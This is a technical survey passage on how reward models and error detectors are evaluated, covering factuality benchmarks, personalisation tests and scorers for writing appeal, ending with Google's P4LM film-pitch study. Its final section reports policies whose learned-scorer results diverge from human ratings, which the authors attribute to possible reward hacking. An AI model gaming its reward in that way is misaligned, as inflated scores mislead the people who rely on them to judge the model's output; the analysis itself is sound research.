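FactCC dates from 2019, when summarisation models were much weaker. Kryściński and colleagues studied those models' mistakes and found that most involved names, numbers or pronouns. They then wrote rules to insert such errors, along with negations, into sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles. For correct examples, they used original sentences and paraphrases made by translating a sentence into another language and back. This produced 1,003,355 training examples, about half of them inconsistent.

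FactCC reached an accuracy of 74.15% on 503 sentences from real summarisation models, with both classes weighted equally. When Kryściński and colleagues trained the same kind of model on general datasets for entailment and fact-checking, it scored 51.51% and 52.07% respectively, so training on planted errors helped. In a test on pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, FactCC ranked the incorrect sentence higher in 30% of pairs, compared with 32.4% for the best earlier entailment model.

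Most of FactCC's remaining mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people spot easily but are hard to express as editing rules. FactCC also evaluated summary sentences one at a time, so it could not check whether they were consistent with each other.

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared planted errors with human-labelled ones as training data for error detectors. They found that the errors in summaries differ considerably from one dataset to another. Simple planted errors, then common in training, did not reflect the errors that models make on XSum, whose one-sentence summaries reword the article heavily. Detectors trained on human labels that marked the specific mistakes also performed better than those trained on planted errors.

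FactCC's rules evidently captured some of the errors in summaries that stay close to the source, but such rules poorly match the errors that arise when a model rewrites freely. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) identifies the same weakness in FactCC. A rule changes one item in a finished sentence, while a summarisation model can make errors when it merges several sentences. One model wrote that Angela Moore was at home enjoying time with "his grandchildren", but in the article Moore is a publicist who says this about the musician B.B. King. FactCC detected that error, but a single swap in a source sentence would not necessarily have produced it.

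### The Factuality subset of RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on both natural and planted errors. Its Factuality subset has 475 questions that people had asked chatbots. Each comes with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, and the reward model has to give the accurate answer the highest score. Random scoring would succeed 25% of the time. A sample question about the differences between Test and one-day cricket comes with no source document, so its answers are judged against real-world facts.

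The construction has four steps:

1. Nine language models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, form the pool that answers the questions. Some answers are natural, and others follow an added instruction to make subtle factual errors.
2. GPT-4o labels every answer as accurate or inaccurate. An answer doesn't count as wrong merely because its writer had instructions to make an error.
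3. Malik and colleagues combine one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones.
4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picks the most accurate of the four. If its choice differs from GPT-4o's label, the set is discarded, which removes about 30% of them.

Some errors are less subtle than instructed. One rejected cricket answer mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes, and another gives each team at least four innings in a Test match, when the maximum is two. The appendix lists 213 natural and 269 prompted items, seven more in total than the 475 in the main table.

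Filtering by a second model's agreement probably removes some hard but valid questions, and it would miss errors that GPT-4o and Claude both make. Malik and colleagues checked some of the examples in this subset themselves, whereas they manually verified every mathematics question.

LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, a language model trained as a judge, had the best Factuality score among the leading models in the paper, at 87.2%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller scalar reward model, scored 84.6%. With 475 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the difference between them may be due to chance. Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 67.4%.

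These figures are not comparable with ranking accuracy on pairs, because the accurate answer has to score higher than three others. If the three comparisons were independent, a scorer that ranked 95% of pairs correctly would get about 86% of the questions right (0.95³).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73.3%, although every question in the subset had passed a check by the same model. The model had to identify the most accurate answer in that check, but the benchmark had it pick the best answer or rate each one separately. This difference in instructions may explain much of the gap, since a judge looking for the best answer can also consider style or detail. Tied ratings and random variation could also contribute.

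Training data also has a large effect. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on two preference datasets, Tulu and Skywork. The best model trained on Tulu scored 75.4% for factuality, against 62.5% for the best trained on Skywork. On questions about staying on topic, Skywork did better, with 92.3% against 76.2% for Tulu. A reward model can thus be much better at detecting irrelevant answers than false ones.

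### Easier errors can still rank the scorers

Malik and colleagues also built versions of the subset in which the rejected answers contained only natural errors, only prompted errors, or a mixture. Reward models did worst on the natural errors. The final subset includes prompted errors partly because using natural errors alone would have left too few questions.

They also report that scores under their different ways of combining answers had a Pearson correlation above 0.85, and conclude that the choice of method is unlikely to favour particular reward models. This figure may not cover the comparison between natural and prompted errors, because they give it after comparing sets of four answers drawn from several models with sets drawn from one.

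If it does include that comparison, the two findings are still compatible. Correlation measures whether scorers that do well on one version also do well on the other, and it ignores a general rise in scores. Take four invented scorers:

| Scorer | Natural errors | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% |
| B | 70% | 88% |
| C | 72% | 84% |
| D | 80% | 92% |

Average accuracy rises from 70.5% on natural errors to 86% on planted ones, and the correlation between the two sets of accuracies is 0.91. Every scorer does better on the planted errors, and D still ranks best and A worst, but B and C switch places. A high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee the right order when two scorers are close. A planted test is more trustworthy for discarding weak scorers than for choosing between two good ones, and its accuracy is a poor estimate of how many natural errors a scorer would catch. Malik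 and colleagues don't give accuracies for each version, so we don't know how much planted errors overstate the accuracy of these reward models.

### Recent results on planted and natural errors

More recent comparisons come mostly from research on hallucination detectors, which flag false or unsupported text. Many of these detectors are classifiers rather than reward models. Belikova and Rykov divide the errors in such tests into natural errors, synthetic errors, and errors that a tester elicits under arranged conditions. The prompted errors in RewardBench 2 are closest to the elicited kind.

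*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned detector reached an F1 score of 99.6% on HaluEval, where a model was prompted to make the errors, but only 66 to 69% on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, which contain natural errors. In the paper's plot of the texts, based on an entailment model's internal representations, the prompted errors in HaluEval are separate from the correct texts, while the natural errors are mixed in with correct texts.

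F1 combines the share of flagged texts that contain errors with the share of faulty texts that the detector flags. If half of the texts are faulty, a detector with no skill can get an F1 of 67% by flagging every text, so the results on natural errors may be no better than that. The datasets also differ in subject and format, so planting errors is probably not the only cause of the gap.

*PARALLAX* (2026) scores error detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random faulty text gets a higher error score than a random correct one. AUROC works like ranking accuracy on unmatched pairs, and 0.5 is chance. In four of six common datasets, the model processes ready-made answers instead of writing its own, which inflated AUROC by up to 0.43. Two detectors that use a model's internal states reached 0.91 on HaluBench, but every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. Reward models usually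 score text that another model has written, so the use of ready-made answers may not affect them in the same way.

Natural errors can also be rare, which makes them hard to collect. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 peer reviews from a machine-learning conference with the papers under review and found hallucinations in 20 reviews (about 1.7%). With only 20 such reviews, each one missed lowers the detection rate by 5 percentage points.

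The low rate also shows a limit of testing with pairs, in which exactly one text always contains an error. Suppose a detector catches 18 of the 20 errors and wrongly flags 5% of the other reviews. It would raise about 57 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be right. Ranking accuracy doesn't measure this, because the scorer only compares two texts and never has to decide whether a text on its own contains an error.

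In arithmetic, researchers can check directly whether planted errors resemble natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) compared about 100,000 planted multiplication errors with the mistakes in 100 of a model's own solutions. The planted errors included 95.3% of the natural ones for Qwen2.5, 96.0% for Llama-3.2 and 99.0% for Gemma-3. A program can match multiplication errors exactly, but a sentence can be false in many more ways, so a tester would first have to decide which factual errors count as the same.

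## Personalisation: pairs that differ in fit to one user

Unlike factual accuracy, a reply's fit depends on the user. Suppose a patient and a doctor both ask what a blood test result means. Reply A explains it in everyday words, while reply B gives reference ranges and a list of possible diagnoses. The patient would probably prefer A and the doctor B, so the pair has an intended order only once the tester specifies the user.

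The reward model therefore needs a third input. If r(x, y, u) is the score of reply y to prompt x for user u, the difference between the two replies is

gap(u) = r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u)

The information about u can be a description, a set of earlier messages or a record of past choices. A positive gap for the patient is weak evidence of personalisation, because the reward model might score A higher for everyone.

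### Showing the same pair to a different user

The strongest control keeps both texts and changes the user, much as Contrast Instructions keeps the replies and changes the question. In the example, the gap should be positive for the patient and negative for the doctor. A reward model that ignores the user gives the same gap for both, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%.

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of more than 20,000 items on this principle. Every context that favours one reply is matched by another that favours the other reply. For example, an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza should give verified nutritional and historical facts in one context and discuss the economic effect on the food industry in the other. GPT-4 Turbo generated the items, and Pitis and colleagues accepted fairly easy ones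 so that people would agree with the intended order of the replies.

The tested models still sometimes failed to take full account of the context. They did best with a specific criterion, less well with a description of the situation, and worst with a single user profile meant to cover every question. A profile rarely mentions the question at hand, so the model has more to work out.

A full reversal is a demanding standard. Suppose A scores 3.0 and B scores 1.0 for the patient, while A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5 for the doctor. The gap falls from 2.0 to 1.0, so the reward model responds to the user, but best-of-N selection would still give both of them A. The tester can report both the average change in the gap and the share of pairs that reverse. If the second user has no strong preference, the tester should expect only a smaller gap.

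Changing the user also changes the text the scorer reads, so even a profile that doesn't match the user might change the scores. *UXBench Pro* (2026) measured this effect with scrambled profiles. An evaluator that could not see the user's profile preferred replies written without it in 62.5% of comparisons. That share fell to 54.8% when the evaluator could see the profile. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of this 7.7-point drop. *UXBench Pro* concludes that the drop comes from the match between user and profile, but the other 43%, about 3.3 points, remained without the match. Matching explained only 34% of the effect for users classed as silent, compared with 66% for expressive users.

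The choice of replacement also matters, because a random user's history may cover different subjects, and a scorer could react to the subject instead of the user's tastes. *Less Is Personal* (2026) offers a useful design, although it studies generating text rather than scoring it. It replaces a record in the user's history with a record of similar content from another user, and compares the result with cruder swaps of random records and whole profiles.

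### Answers written to meet or avoid a rubric

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test with a different question for each user. Its 2,830 questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that links people's questions to their earlier posts. The questions cover arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. Each comes with a rubric of about five aspects that the user wants the answer to address.

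Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers, in at most 100 words each, from the question and up to ten relevant items from the user's history. For the chosen answer, it also received the rubric as a list of aspects that the user expected. For the rejected answer, it received the same aspects described as ones that the user did not expect, with an instruction to avoid them. Both answers therefore use the user's history, but only the chosen one is supposed to meet the rubric.

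Five annotators divided the answers among themselves and rated each from 1 to 5. Ma and colleagues then spent two rounds regenerating answers that the annotators found unsatisfactory. The table gives the average ratings, first for the chosen answers and then for the rejected ones.

| Rating | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94 / 4.55 | 4.96 / 4.66 | 4.99 / 4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.99 / 4.53 | 4.97 / 4.63 | 4.98 / 4.50 |
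| Helpfulness | 4.89 / 4.39 | 4.95 / 4.55 | 4.97 / 4.30 |
| Fit to the rubric | 4.84 / 1.46 | 4.88 / 1.44 | 4.93 / 1.49 |

The large difference in rubric fit shows that Gemini followed its instructions. The annotators judged against a written rubric, so the difference doesn't show whether the users would have preferred the chosen answers.

In Ma and colleagues' own ratings, the rejected answers scored lower than the chosen ones on all three general qualities in all three subject areas. The largest difference was 0.67 points, for helpfulness in Society. This contradicts their further claim that the two answers have equivalent general quality and differ only in personal fit. The averages don't show whether most rejected answers were slightly worse or a minority were much worse.

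One example suggests how the difference arises. A user asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?", and the rubric includes communication with the supervisor. The chosen answer recommends an open conversation and suggests proposing a new research direction. The rejected answer advises the user to move towards more interesting topics but never says whether to tell the supervisor. A reader can see this omission without knowing anything about the user. When a rubric covers what the user asked, an instruction to avoid it will tend to produce a less relevant answer.

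### Accuracy without knowing the user

In the main experiment, the scorers received the question and the answers but not the user's profile. Ma and colleagues left it out because ordinary reward models have not learned to read one. The results therefore show how far a scorer can get without knowing the user:

| Scorer | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.36% | 75.94% | 75.51% |
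| GPT-5.1 | 65.45% | 70.88% | 66.76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.28% | 70.68% | 73.56% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 65.97% | 71.69% | 74.95% |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 48.50% | 58.95% | 55.77% |

Gemini 3 Flash scored highest in every area, but it had generated the answers, which may have given it an advantage. InternLM2-7B-Reward, a much smaller scalar model, scored within one percentage point of it in the Society area.

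The best result, 75.94%, came from a reward model that had no information about the user, so it can't show that reward models struggle with personalisation, as Ma and colleagues suggest. It is more useful as a baseline. A reward model that does receive the user's profile should beat about 76%, not 50%, before a tester credits it with using the profile.

Ma and colleagues attribute the high baseline to overlap between personal rubrics and general preferences, such as those for clear structure and practical advice. In the PhD example, ordinary professional etiquette would also suggest talking to the supervisor. This explanation is plausible, but the lower general ratings of the rejected answers suggest that the baseline is also high because some of those answers are simply worse. The paper's checks for stylistic shortcuts can't rule out a difference in relevance or helpfulness.

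For an upper limit, they gave Gemini 3 Flash the profile and the true rubric, and its accuracy rose to between 97.78% and 99.09%. They attribute the gap of more than 20 points between this and the baseline to genuinely personal preferences. The gap is a poor measure of how many pairs depend on the user, though. Suppose that a blind scorer ranks every pair that general quality can settle correctly, and guesses on the rest. If s is the share that general quality settles, then

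accuracy = s + (1 − s) / 2

An accuracy of 75% gives s = 0.5, so half of the pairs would depend on the user, even though the scorer gets only a quarter of them wrong. This is a rough estimate, because real scorers also make mistakes on pairs where general quality should decide the answer.

A tester could check this more directly with the human ratings, by keeping only the pairs whose answers were rated equal for factuality, relevance and helpfulness and running the blind scorers again. If the remaining pairs differ only in personal fit, the scorers' accuracy should fall close to 50%.

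### Adding the user's history

Giving the scorers the raw profile made them less accurate. According to Ma and colleagues, this happened because the reward models were trained only on prompts and replies, whereas a profile consists of old posts about other questions.

They then trained a language model, the planner, to read the question and the profile and write the rubric the user is likely to have. The reward model received this inferred rubric instead of the old posts. Accuracy recovered to the level reached without a profile and often exceeded it.

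The recovery doesn't establish that the planner learned much about individual users. The planner also receives the question, and "communication with supervisor" is easy to guess from a question about telling a supervisor something. Ma and colleagues report no test in which the planner receives another user's profile. If accuracy stayed the same after such a swap, the benefit would come from spelling out what the question requires, not from the user's history.

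Training reward models to use personal information made some of them more accurate. For models built on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy improved in 12 of 15 cases across five methods and three subject areas, with the largest gain from 49.34% to 56.72%. Results were mixed for models built on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, and one of the best of these fell from 71.15% to 68.55% in Lifestyle. None of the models with personal information matched Gemini 3 Flash without it.

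Even a model that benefits from a user's history may use it wrongly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, studied reward models whose prompts include pairs of replies the user had compared before, with each reply labelled as chosen or rejected. They reversed the labels in selected pairs without changing the texts, so that the history described a user with the opposite tastes. Only 14.05% of the models' originally correct predictions changed.

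The models did use the history. On one of the three datasets, including it raised training accuracy from 48.44% to 97.06% for a Qwen model and from 49.55% to 99.81% for a Llama model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked, without connecting the labels to the replies. Some predictions should stay the same after a reversal, because one reply may be better for almost anyone. But that explanation is weaker for this dataset, because the models could barely fit the training pairs without the history.

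Their remedy is to turn each past comparison into a small change to the model's weights:

new W = old W + η · v · (k(chosen) − k(rejected))ᵀ

Here W is a weight matrix, η sets the size of the change, k is the model's internal representation of a reply, and v is a vector from the part of the model that produces the score. Reversing the labels reverses the sign of the change, so the method can't treat the two histories alike. The method improved accuracy over the best earlier methods by up to 5.85 percentage points.

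These results are a good reason to report accuracy both with and without the user's information. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) includes this comparison, with one setting that supplies a persona, one that retrieves memories of the user and one that gives neither. Comparing them shows whether a profile helps, but testers need to swap in another user's profile to find out whether it has to be the right one.

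### Putting the preference in the prompt

Inferring what a user wants is not difficult if the prompt makes it clear. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this simpler case with 1,097 sets, each containing four replies to the same task. The replies differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then compares the four and writes a separate prompt for each that describes a situation in which that reply is the best choice.

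In one set, the task is to define armed robbery. One prompt comes from somebody preparing legal documents, and the matching reply is short and formal. Another comes from somebody running a safety workshop for teenagers, and the matching reply is long and chatty. All four replies appear with all four prompts, so the design includes the control from the patient and doctor example. A reward model that ignores the prompt can score at most 50% on pairs and 25% on picking the best of four.

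Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar reward model, had the best pairwise accuracy of 24 model configurations, at 69.97%, and picked the best of four replies 49.16% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a far larger model that ranked all four replies in one answer, scored almost the same, at 69.77% and 49.27%. These pairwise accuracies are lower than the 76% on Personalized RewardBench, but they are better evidence that a model adapts to what a user wants, because a model can't reach them by judging general quality alone.

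Zhou and Li also wrote two paraphrases of each prompt and measured how often all three versions produced the same ranking of the four replies. Skywork's ranking stayed the same in 57.95% of cases, and Qwen3-235B's in 16.34%. They shuffled the replies before each ranking, so some of Qwen's instability may come from sensitivity to the order of the replies rather than to the paraphrases.

Consistency means little without accuracy, because a reward model whose scores did not depend on the prompt would be perfectly consistent. Two models trained with DPO kept the same ranking in 56 to 59% of cases, about as often as Skywork, but their pairwise accuracy was only about 55%.

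RMGAP can separate attention to the request from general quality, which Personalized RewardBench can't do because each of its pairs has one user and one intended order. But RMGAP has no user histories and covers only style, so a reward model could do well on it and still be unable to infer from a user's old posts that they want advice about a supervisor. Language models wrote all of RMGAP's replies and tailored prompts, and people checked a 20% sample.

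### Matching a person's own writing

A user's own writing is another source of known answers. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) shows the scorer a sample of an author's work and asks which of two new texts is closer in style. The chosen text is something else by the same author, or a version of the author's text with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The rejected text comes from another author or from a language model that either writes something off-topic or imitates the original author.

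Three scalar reward models scored between 62.8% and 69.2% across the test sets. PersRM-R1-7B, which Li and colleagues trained to reason about style before scoring, reached 92.3% to 94.6%. Llama 3.1 70B did about as well without this training, at 93.7% to 94.3%.

The main test set has 334 pairs from only five authors, none of whom appeared in the training data. A scorer may also get some pairs right without judging the author's style, by rejecting off-topic text or preferring human writing to a machine's imitation. The test measures how closely text resembles an author's writing, which is useful for a tool that drafts emails in somebody's voice. It is less informative about which answers that person wants to read, since someone who writes long, rambling emails may still prefer short replies.

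### Choices that users made themselves

People's choices are the most direct evidence of what they prefer. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) collects such choices in a dataset with a confusingly similar name, PersonalRewardBench. It covers 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models, and 723 participants in PRISM, an international study that focused on values and controversial topics.

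Ryan and colleagues kept users with at least five preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini select questions where personal taste was likely to matter. They then kept only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly. This filter should remove pairs in which one reply is plainly better, which remain a problem in Personalized RewardBench. But it also favours pairs whose replies are nearly equal, where the user might have chosen differently on another day. It also makes the test hard by design for judges similar to those five.

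SynthesizeMe prompts a language model to explain a user's past choices and keeps the explanations that help predict the same user's other choices. It uses these to write a short persona and select informative examples of past choices for the scorer's prompt. The table shows the results with Llama 3.3 70B.

| Scorer | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no user information | 56.69% | 54.35% |
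| Judge with persona and examples | 61.97% | 56.99% |
| Reward model fine-tuned on many users' choices | 71.48% | 63.50% |
| The same kind of reward model with personas | 72.18% | 64.03% |

Personal information helped the judge, but a fine-tuned reward model without it did considerably better. The reward model also beat three earlier personalised methods, which reached at most 60.56% on Chatbot Arena and 58.26% on PRISM. Adding personas to it changed the results by well within the margins of error, about 5 points for Chatbot Arena and 2 for PRISM. So even on pairs selected for personal taste, the choices of other users on the same platform predicted a user's preferences better than a description of that user did.

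Users' real choices can reveal preferences that no rubric mentions, and testing with them avoids the assumption that meeting a rubric makes a user happy. But they don't record whether a user picked a reply for its content, tone or length, so a tester who sees the scorer fail can't tell which of these it missed. The highest achievable accuracy is also unknown, because people are not fully consistent. In Personalized RewardBench, the tester knows exactly which aspects the rejected answer was supposed to avoid, and a scorer that has the rubric can be almost perfectly accurate.

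Ryan and colleagues used a user swap to check the personas themselves. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona strongly matched a given statement. Personas written by the 70-billion-parameter model matched the right user's statement in 56.1% of cases and a random user's in about 46 to 47%. The difference was statistically significant, but personas that match a random user almost as often as their own give a reward model little to personalise with.

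## Appeal, and the case of film recommendations

A tester can check a planted error against a source document and a tailored reply against a user's history, but has no similar standard for appeal. In the *Cold Lantern* example, the more appealing pitch ended with the sound of the sea, while the flattened version kept to short, plain sentences. A viewer who dislikes sales talk might well choose the flattened version, and the tester could not prove that choice wrong. The intended order of an appeal pair is therefore a prediction about what most readers will choose.

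Readers might split 60 to 40 over a pair because they have firm but opposite tastes, and then the result depends on whom the tester recruits. Or the two texts might be so alike that everybody is close to guessing. Showing the pair to the same readers again a few weeks later would help tell these cases apart, since people with firm tastes should mostly repeat their choices.

Records of people's behaviour are an imperfect substitute for asking them. Lin and Ma (2024), in *Generating Attractive and Authentic Copywriting from Customer Reviews*, point out that clicks on a headline depend partly on its subject, so news about politicians may do well during an election whatever the wording. Star ratings have a similar problem, because they usually cover a customer's whole experience of a restaurant, not the description of one dish. Lin and Ma used a language model to label their texts instead. This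 is cheap, but a scorer trained on such labels learns the language model's preferences, and testing it on the same kind of labels can't show whether people share them.

### A scorer for restaurant advertising

Lin and Ma wanted to turn customer reviews into short advertisements. They took 3,622 restaurant reviews from Yelp, extracted aspects such as particular dishes, and had GPT-3.5 write a text about each aspect. When they asked for a "summary", the results were monotonous, so they asked for a "description" instead. GPT-3.5 then ranked texts about the same aspect by how attractive they were.

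Some of the judge's choices were circular, with text A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle, because A would need a higher score than itself. Lin and Ma cleaned the data with a cycle-breaking method, which left 22,602 comparisons for training, 408 for validation and 1,292 for testing. The cleaning probably made the test easier, since a judge is most likely to contradict itself when the texts are closely matched.

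They compared two ways of training the scorer. The first was a Siamese network, which processes both texts with the same weights and learns which one won. The second gave each text a target score:

win rate = comparisons that the text won / comparisons that it took part in

A regression model learned to predict each text's win rate, so a text that won three of its four comparisons had a target of 0.75. The text with the higher prediction ranked first. With DeBERTa, a small language model, regression agreed with GPT-3.5 on 69.50% of the test comparisons and the Siamese network on 65.09%. With BART, another small model, both methods reached 66.25%. A text's win rate also depends on the texts it was compared with, so a dull text compared with duller ones would get a high target.

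Lin and Ma describe the win-rate method as closer to human judgement, but the 69.50% measures agreement with test labels from GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. The scorer could share all of GPT-3.5's peculiarities and still do well.

The allure score was one of three equally weighted rewards that Lin and Ma used to train the final policy. They added an entailment score because they found that pursuing attractiveness alone could make the texts less faithful to the reviews. The third reward measured whether a text answered questions such as how the dish looks. They expected that without it, the policy would settle on empty lines such as "The food is delicious and perfect."

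In a human evaluation on 100 reviews, the final policy beat every alternative, including GPT-3.5, on both attractiveness and faithfulness. Evaluators found it more faithful than the version without reinforcement learning in 55.33% of comparisons and less faithful in 34.33%. These results support combining the rewards, but they don't measure how often the allure scorer itself would pick the text that people prefer.

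### Tests with human labels

More recent tests measure this directly, using pairs of texts that people have compared or rated. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,480 human-labelled pairs of stories from Reddit for testing and another 43,827 pairs for training. The best judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the human preference in 73% of the test pairs, though newer models may do better. Bradley–Terry models and generative judges that learned from the training pairs both reached 78%. In an online study with new stories written by language models, these trained scorers continued to agree with people's preferences.

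*Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which is designed to remove the easier clues to which text people preferred. Both texts in a pair are free of grammatical and factual errors and have similar lengths. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses part of the dataset, describes how the pairs were made. More than 20 language models wrote the texts, with five samples for each request. Eleven professional evaluators trained for eight hours on a common rubric, then rated each text from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance.

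On these pairs, reward models that output a single score averaged 52.7%, barely better than chance. Generative reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict reached 81.8%. Individual models scored as low as 18.2% in one genre and as high as 92% in another. Larger models were not reliably better, and some with 27 billion parameters did worse than others with 7 billion.

*Beyond Correctness* concludes that a scorer needs intermediate reasoning to judge subjective quality. The *LitBench* results count against such a general conclusion, because its Bradley–Terry models, which also output a single score, did as well as its generative ones after training on tens of thousands of story pairs. The two tests use different texts and readers, so they aren't directly comparable. But it's plausible that ordinary reward models have mostly learned to detect errors and other general faults, which WritingPreferenceBench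 holds constant, and that a scalar model can learn literary taste if its training data contains enough of it.

The labels also come from different readers. Reddit's users chose what they enjoyed, whereas the professionals applied a rubric that rewards originality. A scorer for film pitches may not need to satisfy either group, since people may praise a pitch's style without wanting to see the film.

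Small samples are another reason for caution. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* reuses 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench in eight domains, or about 33 per domain. With so few pairs, the accuracy of a scorer that guessed every time would still vary between domains, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A scorer's apparent strengths and weaknesses in different domains could therefore be mostly noise.

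Generative judges can also favour whichever text comes first. *EnGRICH* (2026) tests a method for training generative reward models on human critiques. To account for this bias, it presents each *LitBench* pair in both orders and averages the accuracy over 4,960 verdicts, so a judge that always picked the first text would score exactly 50%. *EnGRICH* also uses 1,959 pairs from the Writing Quality Benchmark, which come from people's choices on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

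None of these tests uses text written to be dull, so they are a useful check on synthetic appeal pairs. If a scorer ranks 95% of synthetic pairs correctly but is near chance on human-labelled ones, the synthetic pairs are probably too easy, or the model's labels don't match readers' tastes.

### Four scorers for film pitches

A film pitch should be accurate, appealing and suited to the viewer. In *Factual and Personalized Recommendations using Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Jeong, Chow and colleagues at Google Research trained a policy called P4LM to write such pitches. The study is early and uses models from Google's old PaLM 2 family, but it reports both the reward models' scores and human ratings for the trained policies, so we can see where the two differ.

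Jeong and colleagues started with MovieLens 25M, a dataset of film ratings by 162,541 users. A standard recommendation method used the ratings to give each user and each film a vector (a list of numbers), so that multiplying a user's vector by a film's vector predicts how highly the user would rate the film. P4LM received these vectors and a description of the film, but no written profile of the user.

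PaLM 2-L, the largest model in the study, wrote the film descriptions from memory. It also wrote a ten-point profile of each user from up to five films the user had rated 4 or higher and up to five they had rated lower. Some entries were guesses, such as that a user was "likely to be intelligent and well-educated" because of the films they liked.

The reward had four parts:

| Quality | What the scorer measures | Training data |
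|---|---|---|
| Precision | Probability that the film description entails the pitch | Existing entailment datasets |
| Appeal | How convincing the pitch is, given the description | Pairs of pitches, with a language model's choice of the more convincing one |
| Personalisation | How well the pitch suits the user, given the user and film vectors | Pairs of a tailored pitch and a less tailored text, plus pairs of tailored pitches that a language model compared |
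| Preference relevance | How similar the pitch is to the written preferences that bear on the film | Similarity scores from a model that turns texts into vectors |

For appeal, a language model received the film's title and description, with an instruction to convince someone to watch the film. A second prompt contained two such pitches and called for an explanation followed by a verdict on which was more convincing. For personalisation, the language model received an existing pitch, the user's profile, and an instruction to "immensely improve it to be more convincing to the user". The rewrite became the chosen text and the original the rejected text. The main description of the method uses a simpler pair, with the tailored pitch as the chosen text and the plain film description as the rejected text.

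The appeal and personalisation scorers are Bradley–Terry models. The preprint's formula for the probability that the chosen pitch wins mistakenly has the rejected pitch's score in the numerator, but the training loss is correct. Jeong and colleagues subtract an average from the appeal scores, so a pitch with a negative score is less appealing than average but not necessarily unappealing.

When P4LM finished a pitch, it received the weighted sum

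reward = 2.0 · precision + 0.1 · appeal + 1.0 · personalisation + 1.0 · relevance

minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Jeong and colleagues found the weights by trying out different combinations.

Precision has the largest weight, but that doesn't mean it mattered most, because the scorers use different scales. Precision is a probability and can't rise by more than 1, while the policies' average personalisation scores differ by more than 10 points. From the supervised model that training started from to P4LM, precision rose from 0.54 to 0.71, appeal from −0.83 to 3.45, and personalisation from −12.28 to −5.94. If the training used these same scales, personalisation added 6.34 to the weighted reward, appeal 0.43 and precision 0.34. Relevance fell slightly, from 93.14 to 90.94.

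Jeong and colleagues evaluated the pitches on 200 pairs of a user and a film. Each pair is a test case that calls for one pitch, not a contrastive pair. On average, P4LM's pitches scored higher than PaLM 2-L's for precision (0.71 against 0.57), personalisation (−5.94 against −8.70) and appeal (3.45 against −1.84), but lower for relevance. Since P4LM was trained using the same scorers, its higher scores mainly confirm that the optimisation worked.

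The preprint used its contrastive pairs to train the scorers. It reports no ranking accuracy for them, so there is no estimate of how often the appeal scorer would pick the pitch that a person finds more appealing. The later conference version, *Factual and Personalized Recommendation Language Modeling with Reinforcement Learning* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024), describes a joint reward for factual consistency, convincingness and personalisation, and uses it both to compare recommendation models and to train one.

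### Where the scorers and the raters disagreed

To see what each scorer contributed, Jeong and colleagues trained four more policies, each with only one of the rewards. They also hired 100 people to rate pitches for 200 combinations of a film description and a user profile. The raters marked from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the pitch drew only on the description, suited the profile, and sounded fluent and convincing.

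The table gives the scorer's average first and the human average second. The highest value in each column is in bold for both.

| Policy trained on | Precision | Personalisation | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | **0.76** / 4.18 | −11.23 / 3.92 | −0.64 / 4.36 |
| Personalisation | 0.47 / 4.33 | **−0.77** / **3.96** | **8.62** / 4.05 |
| Appeal | 0.52 / **4.53** | −6.40 / 3.94 | 6.05 / **4.43** |
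| Preference relevance | 0.50 / 4.44 | −10.61 / 3.93 | 0.72 / 4.39 |

Of the four policies, the one trained on entailment had the highest precision score but the lowest human rating for precision. The one trained on personalisation had the highest appeal score, well above that of the policy trained on appeal itself, but the lowest human rating for appeal. Jeong and colleagues suggest that reward hacking may explain the discrepancy.

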